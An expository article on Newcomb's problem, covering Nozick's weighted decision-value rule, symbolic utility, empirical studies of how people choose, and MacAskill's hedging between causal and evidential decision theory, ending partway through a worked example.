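# Nozick's decision-value rule and other compromises on Newcomb's problem

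## Newcomb's problem and what happens when the amounts change

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. The physicist William Newcomb thought of it in 1960 but never published it. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it through a mutual friend, and his 1969 paper "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice" started a long debate. Two short arguments support opposite acts. Most philosophers who take a side accept one argument and look for the flaw in the other. A minority thinks that each argument has some force, or that the right act depends on the agent's situation. Nozick had joined that minority by 1991.

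In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record of forecasting such choices has already forecast this one. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except what the forecast was.

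| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for one-boxing rests on the predictor's record. Because the predictor almost certainly foresaw the agent's choice, the agent will almost certainly get $1,000 by taking both boxes and $1 million by taking only the opaque box. Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, recalls Newcomb saying that he would just take the opaque box, since there was no point in fighting a God-like being.

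The case for two-boxing is that the predictor has already acted, so the million is either there or not, and in both columns of the table two-boxing pays $1,000 more. Philosophers call this the dominance argument because one act dominates another if it does better whatever the state of the world.

### Two ways of averaging

Decision theorists turn the dispute into one about how to calculate. Both sides multiply the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how much the agent values it) by a probability, and add up the results. They disagree about which probability to use. Evidential expected utility (EEU) uses the probability of the outcome given that the agent does the act:

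EEU(A) = P(O₁ | A) × u(O₁) + … + P(Oₙ | A) × u(Oₙ)

Here A is the act, the O's are its possible outcomes and u is utility. P(O | A) measures how strongly the act indicates the outcome, whether or not the act helps cause it. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent should choose the act with the highest EEU.

Causal expected utility (CEU) counts only what the act can bring about. There are several formulas for it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* compares. David Lewis's, from 1981, lists the different ways K₁, K₂ and so on in which things might depend causally on what the agent does, and gives each a probability that stays the same whichever act the agent is considering:

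CEU(A) = P(K₁) × u(A and K₁) + … + P(Kₙ) × u(A and Kₙ)

According to causal decision theory (CDT), the agent should maximise causal expected utility (CEU). In Newcomb's problem, only two K's (states outside the agent's control) matter: the million is already in the box, or it isn't.

Now suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever act the agent chooses, and let the first box hold X dollars. Suppose also that utility rises in step with money. Then:

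EEU(one-boxing) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

EEU(two-boxing) = 0.99 × X + 0.01 × ($1,000,000 + X) = X + $10,000

One-boxing has the higher EEU whenever X, the sum in the first box, is below $980,000. Above that amount, someone following EDT takes both boxes. For a predictor with accuracy p, the break-even amount is (2p − 1) × $1,000,000, so it falls to $800,000 if the predictor is right 90% of the time. With the original $1,000 in the first box, EDT favours one-boxing as long as the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

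For CEU, let q be the agent's probability that the million is already there:

CEU(one-boxing) = q × $1,000,000

CEU(two-boxing) = q × ($1,000,000 + X) + (1 − q) × X = q × $1,000,000 + X

Two-boxing wins by exactly X, whatever q is. CDT therefore recommends two-boxing for any sum above zero.

### Nozick's case for two-boxing in 1969

Dominance reasoning can go wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a student reasons that studying is wasted effort if he will pass, and also if he will fail, so he shouldn't study. He overlooks that studying raises his chance of passing. Whether one act dominates also depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out that two-boxing dominates if the columns of the table are "forecast one-boxing" and "forecast two-boxing". If the columns are "predictor right" and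 "predictor wrong", neither act dominates, and one-boxing looks like a sensible bet on a predictor who is usually right. So a two-boxer needs to explain when dominance reasoning applies.

In *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, a pair of lectures from 1991, Nozick restates his account of what to do when EEU conflicts with dominance. Some conditional probabilities reflect an act's influence on the state of the world, and others do not. On his account, if the two principles conflict and the probabilities used in EEU reflect no such influence, the agent should ignore EEU.

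He supported this with examples, the best known of which links a disease to a career. In Schmidtz and Wright's retelling, Joe knows that his father is either Stu or Tom. Stu died of an inheritable disease that is genetically linked to an academic bent. Tom did not have the disease. Joe would rather be an academic than an athlete, but he notices that if he goes into athletics, he is less likely to be Stu's son, and so less likely to get the disease.

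Suppose escaping the disease is worth 100 to Joe and an academic career is worth 5. Suppose also that the chance of disease is 60% if he becomes an academic and 20% if he becomes an athlete. The EEU of academia is 0.4 × 100 + 5 = 45, and the EEU of athletics is 0.8 × 100 = 80. CEU puts academia ahead by 5, because Joe's choice of career doesn't change his parentage. Nozick thought it absurd to give up the preferred career for the sake of better odds. If he is right, high EEU alone is not a good enough reason to act, and the agent can no more influence the million in the opaque box than Joe can influence his genes.

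One-boxers reply that they end up rich. Defenders of CDT answer that the problem happens to reward irrational people. Anyone who agrees about Joe but still wants to one-box has to find a relevant difference between the two cases. Two-boxers, in turn, have to explain away a very large and predictable gap in winnings. By 1991 Nozick found the reasoning "quite compelling on all sides" and thought it unreasonable to be certain of any one principle. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, still reports no consensus between EDT and CDT.

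### Changing the sum in the first box

Nozick was moved towards a compromise by a detail that few people had looked at, the $1,000. With the 99% predictor, the two calculations give the following results for other sums.

| Sum in the first box | EEU lead of one-boxing | CEU lead of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $979,999 | $1 |
| $1,000 | $979,000 | $1,000 |
| $900,000 | $80,000 | $900,000 |
| $979,000 | $1,000 | $979,000 |

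If the smaller sum is lowered to $1, the dominance argument for taking both boxes works exactly as well as before, as it would for one cent or even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a cent. Yet Nozick thinks few convinced two-boxers would still take both boxes and give no weight to the thought that one-boxers almost always get a million. If the sum is raised to $900,000, EEU still favours leaving it behind. Nozick thinks few convinced one-boxers would feel comfortable doing so when they would be better off with both boxes whether or not the million is there.

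Under EDT, the right choice is one box in every row of the table, and under CDT it is two. A person who switches between rows is therefore not strictly following either theory, and Nozick infers that "no one has complete confidence in the argument he or she follows". He then proposed a rule that gives weight to both EEU and CEU. Other philosophers attribute the switching to uncertainty about which theory is correct.

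The inference is plausible, but a two-boxer can also hesitate for reasons that involve no doubt about CDT. At $1, a two-boxer may not care about the dollar, or may slightly suspect that the choice affects the prediction after all. A suspicion of about one in a million would be enough, since acting on it costs only a dollar.

Risk aversion complicates the $900,000 case. Two-boxing guarantees at least $900,000, while one-boxing carries a 1% chance of getting nothing. Nozick concedes that utility is not linear in money but thinks this makes no great difference. He is right if the risk aversion is mild. If utility grows with the square root of the winnings, for example, the break-even amount for EDT falls only from $980,000 to about $972,000. But a stronger aversion to risk could push it below $900,000, and then a one-boxer could switch to two-boxing while still following EDT. The argument would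 be stronger with a somewhat smaller sum in the first box or a more accurate predictor.

Nozick bases all of this on what he expects "few of us" to do, and he reports no survey or experiment.

### How people actually choose

A direct test would be easy to design by offering people the choice with different sums in the first box and counting how many switch, but no such experiment appears to have been published. Nozick knew of two earlier discussions that varied the amounts. In a 1988 paper, Jordan Howard Sobel considered raising the sum in the first box to almost $1 million, but not lowering it. In 1979, Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson considered changing only the sum in the opaque box.

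There is decent evidence on how people choose, at least for the standard sums. Nozick's impression in 1969 was that people "divide almost evenly", and this has held up fairly well among philosophers. PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from a 2020 poll of 1,785 philosophers, give 31.19% for one box, 39.03% for two boxes and 30.81% for other answers. These shares exclude the 714 people who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. The 48 specialists in decision theory favoured two boxes much more strongly, by 73% to 21%.

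The 31% who gave other answers include the undecided, so that figure doesn't measure support for a compromise. Only about half a percent of respondents endorsed both one box and two boxes, although someone with a view like Nozick's might well have picked "other". The figures also combine those who accept an answer with those who lean towards it, so they don't measure how confident anyone was.

Results for non-philosophers vary widely. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* collects three earlier counts and adds two experiments. The earlier counts come from readers who wrote to Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* in 1974, MacCrimmon and Larsson's study, and a 1992 experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky.

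| Group | People | One-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Gardner's readers | 652 | 74% |
| MacCrimmon and Larsson | 19 | 89% |
| Shafir and Tversky | 40 | 65% |
| *The Implicit Decision Theory*, experiment 1 | 99 | 85% |
| *The Implicit Decision Theory*, experiment 2 | 92 | 34% |

Gardner's readers were volunteers who had just read an argument for each side. MacCrimmon and Larsson's participants may have believed that their choice retroactively changed the prediction. Shafir and Tversky tried to rule out this belief by making the predictor a (fictitious) computer program that used an existing database. Most participants still one-boxed, which Shafir and Tversky attributed to "quasi-magical" thinking: people act as if they could affect the outcome without actually believing it. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) disputes that this was a real Newcomb problem. Participants may have had no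 clear idea of the stakes, and they may not have been convinced that the program's accuracy applied to them in particular. If the stakes were unclear to them, the results are poor evidence about how the amounts affect people's choices.

The two newer experiments used a game show. A host offers the participant $1,000, and a machine with a perfect record over two million predictions has already paid $1 million into the participant's bank account if it predicted they would refuse the offer. Refusing the $1,000 is equivalent to one-boxing. The second experiment added a sentence saying that the machine collects its information before the show. It also raised the number of comprehension questions from two to four, so that participants had to think about what happens when the machine is wrong, and recruited from a different website. One-boxing fell from 85% in the first experiment to 34% in the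 second. Nobody can be sure which of the three changes mattered, but *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* attributes most of the drop to the extra questions. Both experiments excluded more than two thirds of their recruits, largely for failing checks on attention and understanding.

A swing of that size suggests that many lay people are not firmly committed to either argument, which is roughly what Nozick would expect. But the swing was between different people who read slightly different stories, and the sums of money did not change. It could equally reflect different beliefs about how the machine works.

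*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) is the study closest to Nozick's $1 case, because its guaranteed sum was $1. In the first experiment, 200 people learned either that an AI system had predicted their choice or that a random wheel had settled the contents of the other box, with the same payoffs. In pooled data from this and a second experiment, the AI version multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). So telling people that their choice has been predicted leads many of them to forgo a small sure gain. But the study had no matching group with a larger guaranteed sum, so it can't show that the small size of the sum mattered.

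Nozick's argument assumes that people are moved both by what an act causes and by what it indicates. The only psychological study he knew of that tried to separate the two was George Quattrone and Amos Tversky's 1984 paper on causal and "diagnostic" contingencies, which is about self-deception and the voter's illusion. He cites it in a footnote for making the distinction, but draws no result from it about Newcomb's problem.

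More recent data count somewhat against him. Defenders of CDT often say that a sensible two-boxer would still be glad to learn that they had one-boxed, because it would be a sign that they were rich. In *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, participants imagined waking up with no memory of their choice and said which choice they would prefer to discover. In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 two-boxers preferred to discover that they had two-boxed. Some of them may just have wanted to hear that they had stuck to their own judgement. Still, if two-boxers commonly felt torn between the two arguments, more than five would probably have hoped to discover that they had one-boxed.

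## Nozick's rule: adding causal, evidential and symbolic utility

Nozick presented his rule in the second of his 1991 lectures. The lectures set out the argument of the first two chapters of his 1993 book, *The Nature of Rationality*. He starts with someone who has some confidence in CEU and some in EEU. That person gives each a weight, Wc for the causal principle and We for the evidential one, and scores every act by its decision-value (DV):

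DV(A) = Wc × CEU(A) + We × EEU(A)

The person then chooses the act with the highest decision-value.

At this stage the weights represent the agent's confidence in each principle, and an agent who became certain of CDT would set We to zero. Nozick then makes the stronger claim that both principles are legitimate and that the weights are "measures of the legitimate force of each principle". On this view there is no single correct principle, so an agent with no doubts left would still count both. People's tendency to switch when the sums change fits both readings, so it doesn't favor the stronger claim.

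### Break-even amounts

Take the 99% predictor again, with X dollars in the first box. Let the two weights add up to 1, and count each dollar as one unit of utility. One-boxing leads by $980,000 − X in EEU and trails by X in CEU, so:

DV(one-boxing) − DV(two-boxing) = We × ($980,000 − X) − Wc × X = $980,000 × We − X

The break-even amount is therefore $980,000 × We.

| We | Break-even amount | Choice at $1 | Choice at $1,000 | Choice at $900,000 |
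|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | $0.98 | two boxes | two boxes | two boxes |
| 0.0005 | $490 | one box | two boxes | two boxes |
| 0.01 | $9,800 | one box | one box | two boxes |
| 0.5 | $490,000 | one box | one box | two boxes |
| 0.95 | $931,000 | one box | one box | one box |

The rule produces the switching that Nozick expected, but only if the agent gives the evidential principle very little weight. To take both boxes when the transparent box holds $1,000, an agent needs an evidential weight We below about 0.00102, so the causal principle must get at least 979 times as much weight. To switch to one box when the amount drops to $1, the same agent needs We above about 0.00000102. Anyone who gives the evidential principle even 1% of the weight takes one box in the standard problem.

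Nozick says that people choose differently because they weight the principles differently. If so, the 73% of decision theorists in the PhilPapers survey who favoured two boxes give EEU almost no weight, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each principle gets due weight. Their weight on EEU has to be so small because the rule adds amounts of utility, and a million dollars is far more than a thousand. If the opaque box held at most $10,000, an agent could give EEU a weight of up to about 10% and still take both boxes for the extra $1,000.

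The rule also reverses part of Nozick's 1969 position. He had thought it absurd for Joe to give up an academic career because it indicated a disease that it didn't cause, but the rule gives that consideration some weight. With the earlier numbers, athletics leads by 35 in EEU and academia by 5 in CEU, so Joe should become an athlete if We is above 12.5%. Nozick tries to make this seem less absurd by pointing to Calvinists, who valued signs of salvation that did nothing to bring it about. The example shows only that some people have reasoned this way, which doesn't justify the reasoning.

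### Does the formula count causal effects twice?

The probabilities in EEU already reflect whatever the act causes. So when an agent takes both boxes, the money in the first box counts once under CEU and again under EEU. Nozick notices this double counting and asks whether the evidential term should cover only the part of the probabilities that doesn't come from causal influence.

On that reading, X counts only under CEU, and one-boxing leads by $980,000 in evidential expected utility whatever the first box holds. The break-even amount becomes $980,000 × We/Wc. With equal weights, it rises from $490,000 to $980,000, the same amount at which a follower of EDT would switch. The change doesn't help two-boxers, who still need a We below about 0.00102.

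A compromise between two theories shouldn't contradict them when they agree, but the revised formula can do so when We is larger than Wc. Suppose We is 0.6, Wc is 0.4 and the first box holds $1,200,000. Two-boxing brings at least $1,200,000 and one-boxing brings at most $1,000,000, so EDT and CDT both recommend two boxes. The revised formula still favours one box, because 0.6 × $980,000 is more than 0.4 × $1,200,000.

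Under the original formula, an act with both the higher CEU and the higher EEU always has the higher weighted sum. The formula is equivalent to removing the overlap between CEU and EEU and then giving the causal part a weight of Wc + We. Counting causal effects twice therefore ensures that they never count for less than outcomes the act merely indicates, which seems a good reason to leave the formula alone.

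### The pill argument

Nozick argues that neither CEU nor EEU is adequate alone by imagining pills that turn people into consistent followers of one or the other. Suppose the world will offer many Newcomb's problems with large payoffs. Predictors will foresee that people who have taken the EEU-pill will one-box, so those people will get rich. Since taking the pill causes these gains, CEU itself recommends taking it.

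Now suppose that a follower of EEU will mostly face choices like Joe's. They will keep giving up things they want because those things are signs of misfortune. They can foresee this, so EEU recommends taking the CEU-pill (assuming that taking it isn't itself a sign of bad genes). Nozick concludes that there may be no single decision principle that is best in every possible world, and that weights let an agent adapt to the actual one.

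The first half of the argument depends on taking the pill before the prediction. Nozick asks whether EEU could ever recommend the CEU-pill when CEU does not, and says this would create many difficulties. A simpler conflict arises if the agent chooses a pill after the prediction and the predictor also foresaw which pill it would be. Each principle then recommends its own pill, which recreates the original disagreement. In the standard problem, the EEU-pill has an EEU of $990,000 and the CEU-pill has an EEU of $11,000, but the CEU-pill's CEU is $1,000 higher.

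A defender of CDT can also accept everything Nozick says about the pills and still give EEU no weight in any particular choice. Someone may benefit from becoming a certain kind of person even if it isn't rational to act as that person does. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two early causal decision theorists whom Nozick quotes, made much the same point about one-boxers who get rich.

The rule does better in a world containing both problems. An agent with a We of 5% one-boxes at $1,000 and, in Joe's position, chooses academia, so this agent does better there than a strict follower of either principle. But this result depends on the stakes. If the disease were ten times as bad, Joe's threshold would fall from 12.5% to 1.25%, and the same agent would give up academia. A fixed weight makes the choice depend on how much is at stake, whereas the usual objection to Joe's reasoning is that his career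 has no effect on his genes, however bad the disease is.

### What could fix the weights?

Nozick lets the weights vary with the type of situation, but he has no theory of what they should be. He says he would welcome one, just as he would welcome a theory of prior probabilities, which are a Bayesian reasoner's degrees of belief before seeing any evidence.

In a 1994 review of *The Nature of Rationality* in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Ian Hacking describes the result as a continuum of decision rules from which the agent chooses. He sees a discouraging precedent in Rudolf Carnap's *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952), which described infinitely many ways of making predictions, from jumping to conclusions to ignoring all evidence. A rational person was supposed to find a comfortable point between these extremes. Hacking considers that project a dead end, though he grants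 that the comparison proves nothing against Nozick.

Comparing the weights to prior probabilities makes the rule look better than it is. People who start with different priors often converge as they see the same evidence, but two people with different weights could watch a million rounds of Newcomb's problem, agree about every fact, and still disagree about what to do. They could choose the weights that lead to the best results, but that already applies a causal standard.

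Schmidtz and Wright accept that nobody should have absolute confidence in one principle. They trace the doubt to the causal structure of the problem, which the agent has to take on trust. Their explanation turns out to fit the same behaviour. Suppose a follower of CDT thinks there is a probability c that the choice influences the prediction as strongly as the predictor's record suggests. One-boxing then leads in CEU by:

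c × ($980,000 − X) − (1 − c) × X = $980,000 × c − X

This is Nozick's result with c in place of We. Someone with a 1% suspicion that they can influence the prediction will switch at $9,800, and so will someone who gives EEU a legitimate weight of 1%. An observer cannot tell them apart by how their choices change with the sums.

Separating the two explanations requires removing the suspicion. Schmidtz and Wright imagine that the agent is walking out with the opaque box under one arm when someone offers them the $1,000. They think nobody would hesitate to take it. But if the predictor foresaw the response to this offer, under Nozick's rule the agent should refuse whenever We is above 0.00102. Anyone who one-boxes in the original story but takes the money here was probably unsure about the causal facts. However, a convinced follower of EDT would refuse the money, so the case is more controversial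 than Schmidtz and Wright suggest.

### Symbolic utility

Other considerations can enter the sum with weights of their own. Nozick adds symbolic utility (SU), the utility that an act draws from what it stands for:

DV(A) = Wc × CEU(A) + We × EEU(A) + Ws × SU(A)

Nozick models symbolic utility on Freudian explanations of neurotic behaviour. For a compulsive hand-washer, washing may symbolise being free of guilt, so it takes on some of the high value the person places on being free of guilt. In ordinary decision theory, an act already gets value from the outcomes it causes. Nozick adds a symbolic connection to the causal and evidential ones, but the utility an act gets through it is of the ordinary kind.

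One sign of symbolic utility is that people persist with an act despite strong evidence that it doesn't have its supposed effect. Nozick suggests that some anti-drug measures have this kind of utility because they symbolise reducing drug use, and that a reformer may have to replace them with something that symbolises the goal equally well. He is wary of symbols that lead people to do serious harm, but he doesn't regard symbolic utility as a mistake in general. He counts ethical conduct among the best ways to symbolise what people value most.

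Nozick keeps symbolic utility (SU) separate partly because it need not follow the expected-utility formula. In that formula, a 10% chance of reaching a goal is worth a tenth as much as reaching it for sure, but a 10% chance may not symbolise the goal at all. Certainty can also have a symbolic value of its own, which would make the step from 90% to 100% matter more than the step from 80% to 90%. Nozick thinks this could help to explain the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices in which people favour certainty in a way that violates expected-utility theory.

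Symbolic utility could also favour two-boxing. Suppose We is 0.1 and two-boxing symbolises being rational. When the transparent box holds $1,000, one-boxing leads by $97,000 on the causal and evidential terms, so the agent takes both boxes if the symbolic term is worth more than that. When it holds $1, the lead is $97,999. The agent will therefore make the same choice in both cases unless the symbolic term falls between these two figures or shrinks with the sum in the box. The term can explain why someone who respects the evidential argument takes two boxes, but it makes switching between the two cases harder to explain.

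### Two Prisoner's Dilemmas

Nozick applies the full rule to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. CDT therefore recommends defecting. If the players are alike, EDT can recommend cooperating, because one player's cooperation is a sign that the other will cooperate too. Nozick varies the payoffs, as he does with Newcomb's problem. The first number in each cell is the agent's utility and the second is the other player's.

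| First game | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1000, 1000 | 0, 1001 |
| Agent defects | 1001, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Second game | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | −200, 500 |
| Agent defects | 500, −200 | 2, 2 |

Nozick describes mutual cooperation in the second game as only slightly better than mutual defection, which this report values at 2. He expects people to find cooperation rational in the first game and defection rational in the second.

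Suppose there is a 90% chance that the other player will do whatever the agent does. In the first game, cooperation's EEU is 799 higher than defection's, and its CEU is only 1 lower, so the agent should cooperate if We is above 1/800. In the second game, defection's EEU is about 69 higher than cooperation's, so a strict follower of EDT would also switch from cooperating in the first game to defecting in the second. The switch is evidence for a compromise only if the chance of a match exceeds about 99.86%, because EDT then recommends cooperation in both games.

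At 100%, cooperation leads by 1 in EEU, so an agent following EDT should cooperate. Defection leads in CEU by between 202 and 497, depending on how likely the agent thinks the other player is to cooperate. Under Nozick's rule, the agent should therefore defect unless We is above a threshold of at least 99.5%. Nozick considers the objection that someone certain of a match should simply compare 3 with 2 and cooperate. He answers that two rational players may match because both have looked at all four cells and decided to defect, so they can't begin by ruling out the cells in which their choices differ.

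In her 1991 paper *Newcomb's problem, prisoners' dilemma, and collective action*, the philosopher Susan Hurley challenges the need for an evidential term. She argues that evidential reasoning seems attractive only where cooperative reasoning would lead to the same act. Two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma have a collective causal power to bring about the outcome they both prefer. Joe has nobody to cooperate with, which would explain why avoiding academia looks foolish. Hurley's account distinguishes these cases by their structure, which a fixed evidential weight (*W*ₑ) cannot do. Her account is harder to apply to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has already acted and need not want anything from the agent.

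Symbolic utility matters here because cooperating may symbolise being a cooperative person. In the second game, with equal causal and evidential weights, a 90% chance of a match and even odds that the other player cooperates, the causal and evidential terms together favour defection by about 209. The symbolic term would have to favour cooperation by more than that to make cooperating rational, in a game where mutual cooperation yields 3. It can also favour defection, since Nozick notes that for some people defecting symbolises being rational and unsentimental. Without independent evidence of what an act means to someone, the symbolic term could be made to fit almost any choice.

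Nozick hopes his rule can also help explain why rational players would cooperate in repeated games. The economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson had shown in 1982 that a small chance that the other player will cooperate can make it rational to start by cooperating. Economists usually attributed that chance to the possibility that the other player was irrational. If decision-value is the correct standard, fully rational players who know that they both follow it may give cooperation some probability. Nozick doesn't work out which weights would be enough for this.

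### Is symbolic utility a separate term?

An alternative is to include symbolic value in the outcomes. If Wc and We add up to 1, adding Ws × SU(A) to every payoff in an act's row produces the same ranking as the separate term. Nozick replies that the right amount depends on the whole table. Cooperation symbolizes being cooperative because of how its payoffs compare with those of defection, for both players, and the same act with the same outcomes could symbolize something else if the other available acts were different. This is a good reason to work out the amount separately for each game, but it doesn't show that the amount can't then be added to the payoffs.

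He also sees a regress. If an agent's reasons for an act affect its utility, then listing that utility among the consequences changes the reasons, which changes the utility again. But the utility might converge to a stable value, so the regress isn't clearly fatal.

If an act's symbolic meaning depends on the available options, an agent's preferences could be circular. The agent could prefer A to B when those are the only options, B to C when those are, and C to A when those are, because each act's meaning changes with the alternative. Someone with these preferences may pay for a series of trades that leaves them with what they started with. Nozick expects that his rule will sometimes lack desirable formal features, but he doesn't investigate which. The risk comes from the symbolic term and from varying weights, because with fixed weights and no symbolic term the rule is an average of causal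 and evidential expected utility.

Wesley Cooper defends the separate term for symbolic utility in *Nozick, Ramsey, and Symbolic Utility* (2008). In 1926, Frank Ramsey showed how to measure a person's beliefs and desires from their preferences among bets. His method needs an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth doesn't matter to the person in itself. If someone hates rain, their attitude to a bet on rain reflects their feelings about the weather as well as the prize. Cooper compares symbolic utility to the value of propositions that are not neutral. He argues that symbolic utility can't be reduced to expected utility, because Ramsey had to recognise non-neutral propositions before he could construct expected utility. Cooper concludes that decision-value should replace expected utility as the central idea of normative decision theory, with expected utility as a good enough approximation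 when nothing symbolic is at stake.

The comparison fits Nozick's requirement that we measure utilities in situations where acts have no relevant evidential or symbolic connections. But Ramsey sets the non-neutral propositions aside so that the measurement will work. The need to handle them separately doesn't settle whether to add them back as a weighted term. *Nozick, Ramsey, and Symbolic Utility* also does little to resolve Newcomb's problem, because an agent for whom the boxes symbolise nothing still has to choose between causal and evidential expected utility.

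## Hedging between decision theories

Nozick first treated his weights as degrees of confidence, then decided that they measured something else. The philosopher William MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, develops the reading that Nozick left behind. He thinks agents should take account of decision-theoretic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which decision theory is correct. Someone can know every fact about the boxes except what the predictor forecast, and still be unsure whether to follow EDT or CDT. MacAskill's agent multiplies each theory's expected utility by their credence in that theory (how likely they think it is to be right) and adds up the results. He calls the total meta expected value (MEV):

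MEV(A) = P(CDT) × CEU(A) + P(EDT) × EEU(A)

This is Nozick's two-term sum with credences as the weights, so the break-even amounts carry over.

In hedging, unlike in Nozick's rule, the weights are credences in rival theories, so they sum to one and arguments can change them. Someone who hears a good new objection to EDT has a reason to lower its weight, but Nozick has no account of what would justify such a change. Credences also explain why the two terms are added, since that is how one calculates any expected value. Nozick's rule competes with EDT and CDT, whereas hedging tells people how to act while they are unsure which of the two is true.

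MacAskill thinks Nozick had no reason to go further, because we are already uncertain and that uncertainty explains the switching. But MacAskill overlooks the pill argument when he says Nozick gives no argument for the stronger view.

### Gum and wishes

MacAskill sharpens Nozick's examples by replacing the money with lives. A transparent box holds a wish that will save a million terminally ill children. An opaque box holds another such wish and a stick of gum if a perfect predictor forecast one-boxing, and is empty otherwise.

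Under EDT, one-boxing is better by a stick of gum, because both choices save a million children but only one-boxing also yields the gum. Under CDT, two-boxing is better by a million lives, because it adds the transparent wish to whatever is in the opaque box. Suppose the gum is worth a millionth of a life. For an agent with 99% credence in EDT and 1% in CDT, the credence-weighted advantage is 0.99 millionths of a life for one-boxing and 10,000 lives for two-boxing. MacAskill thinks that two-boxing is clearly right here. If the gum is in the transparent box and the only wish is in the opaque one, the stakes are reversed, and he thinks that one-boxing is clearly right.

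He then combines the two problems. There are two opaque boxes and two transparent boxes, one with gum and one with a wish. Each transparent box is paired with an opaque box, and taking it affects only the prediction for that opaque box. The table shows how far each act falls short of the best one under each theory.

| Boxes taken | Shortfall under EDT | Shortfall under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Both opaque boxes | none | about a million lives |
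| Both opaque boxes and the gum | about a million lives | a million lives |
| Both opaque boxes and the wish | a stick of gum | a stick of gum |
| All four | a million lives | none |

A hedger takes the wish and leaves the gum, even though both EDT and CDT reject that act. MacAskill says that the agent ought in one sense to do what the correct theory recommends, and in another sense to hedge. Nozick's rule picks the same act for most weightings of the two theories, but it implies that the act is simply right and that both theories are wrong about the case. MacAskill considers this implication a distortion, but a follower of Nozick could accept it.

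### The Smoking Lesion and the Psychopath Button

Hedging may also explain why people side with CDT in one famous case and with EDT in another.

In the Smoking Lesion, Susan believes that smoking and lung cancer go together only because a lesion tends to cause both. She would rather smoke than not, whether or not she will get cancer. Under CDT she should smoke, but under EDT she should abstain, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. Most people think she should smoke, just as they think Joe should become an academic.

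In the Psychopath Button, which Andy Egan published in 2007, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them and is almost certain that he isn't one. But he is also confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he strongly prefers living among psychopaths to dying. Suppose that killing all the other psychopaths is worth 1 to Paul and that his own death would cost him 500. He puts the chance that he is a psychopath at 0.1%, rising to 95% if he presses. Then:

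CEU(pressing) = 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 500 = 0.499

EEU(pressing) = 0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 500 = −474.95

Not pressing scores 0 under both theories, so CDT recommends pressing, which strikes most people as a mistake. Because so much more is at stake under EDT, a hedger needs just over 0.1% credence in EDT to decide against pressing.

MacAskill compares cases by dividing EDT's lead for its preferred act by CDT's lead for the opposite act. He would be indifferent between $1,000 for sure and a 1% chance of $1 million, so the ratio in the standard Newcomb's problem is about 99 to 1. He puts the Smoking Lesion at about 10 to 1 and the Psychopath Button above 99 to 1. On these figures, a hedger follows EDT in Newcomb's problem if their credence in EDT is above 1%, but in the Smoking Lesion only if it is above about 9%. Someone with a 5% credence in EDT would therefore smoke, one-box and refuse to press.

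If this is right, changing the stakes should change people's reactions. In MacAskill's variant of the first case, the lesion makes people smoke before they are 35 and then burst into flames on their 35th birthday. Susan turns 35 tomorrow and has only a slight whim to smoke. MacAskill thinks she clearly shouldn't. Some causal decision theorists told him that she should, and he suspects that their theory has biased their judgement. His own view could have biased his judgement too, and his ratios come from his own sense of how Susan and Paul would trade off the outcomes.

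The philosopher James Joyce explains the Psychopath Button without giving EDT any credence. As Paul starts to favour pressing, he gains evidence that he is a psychopath, which makes pressing look worse. As he turns against it, pressing looks better again. He ends up with beliefs that give both options the same CEU. MacAskill objects that this account makes pressing permissible, when it seems to be a mistake.

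### Why MacAskill thinks hedging helps CDT

An intuition in favour of one-boxing in Newcomb's problem supports no more than a small credence in EDT, because on MacAskill's ratio a 2% credence is enough to justify one-boxing. He suggests testing intuitions where the stakes are equal, with $10 in the transparent box and either $20 or nothing in the opaque one. With a perfect predictor, EDT then favours one-boxing by $10 and CDT favours two-boxing by $10. MacAskill, who used to be a committed one-boxer, feels almost no inclination to one-box in this case. The inclination begins when the opaque box might contain about twenty times the sum in the transparent one, which corresponds to a credence in EDT of about 5%.

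He also criticizes the argument that one-boxers are right because they end up rich. He constructs a case in which evidential reasoning predictably leaves people worse off by making the agent's choice evidence about which theory is true. Sophie has 51% credence in EDT and 49% in CDT. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth about 2 million lives and two-boxing about 1 million. Under CDT, one-boxing is worth about 2 million and two-boxing about 3 million, because she starts out almost certain that the opaque box is full. She also thinks that she is typical and that what typical people do is good evidence about which theory is right, so if she two-boxes, her credence in CDT will rise to 60%.

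A causal hedger uses Sophie's present credences, since her choice can't affect which theory is true. An evidential hedger uses the credences she would have given each act. In millions of lives, two-boxing is then worth:

Causal hedging: 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98

Evidential hedging: 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 3 = 2.20

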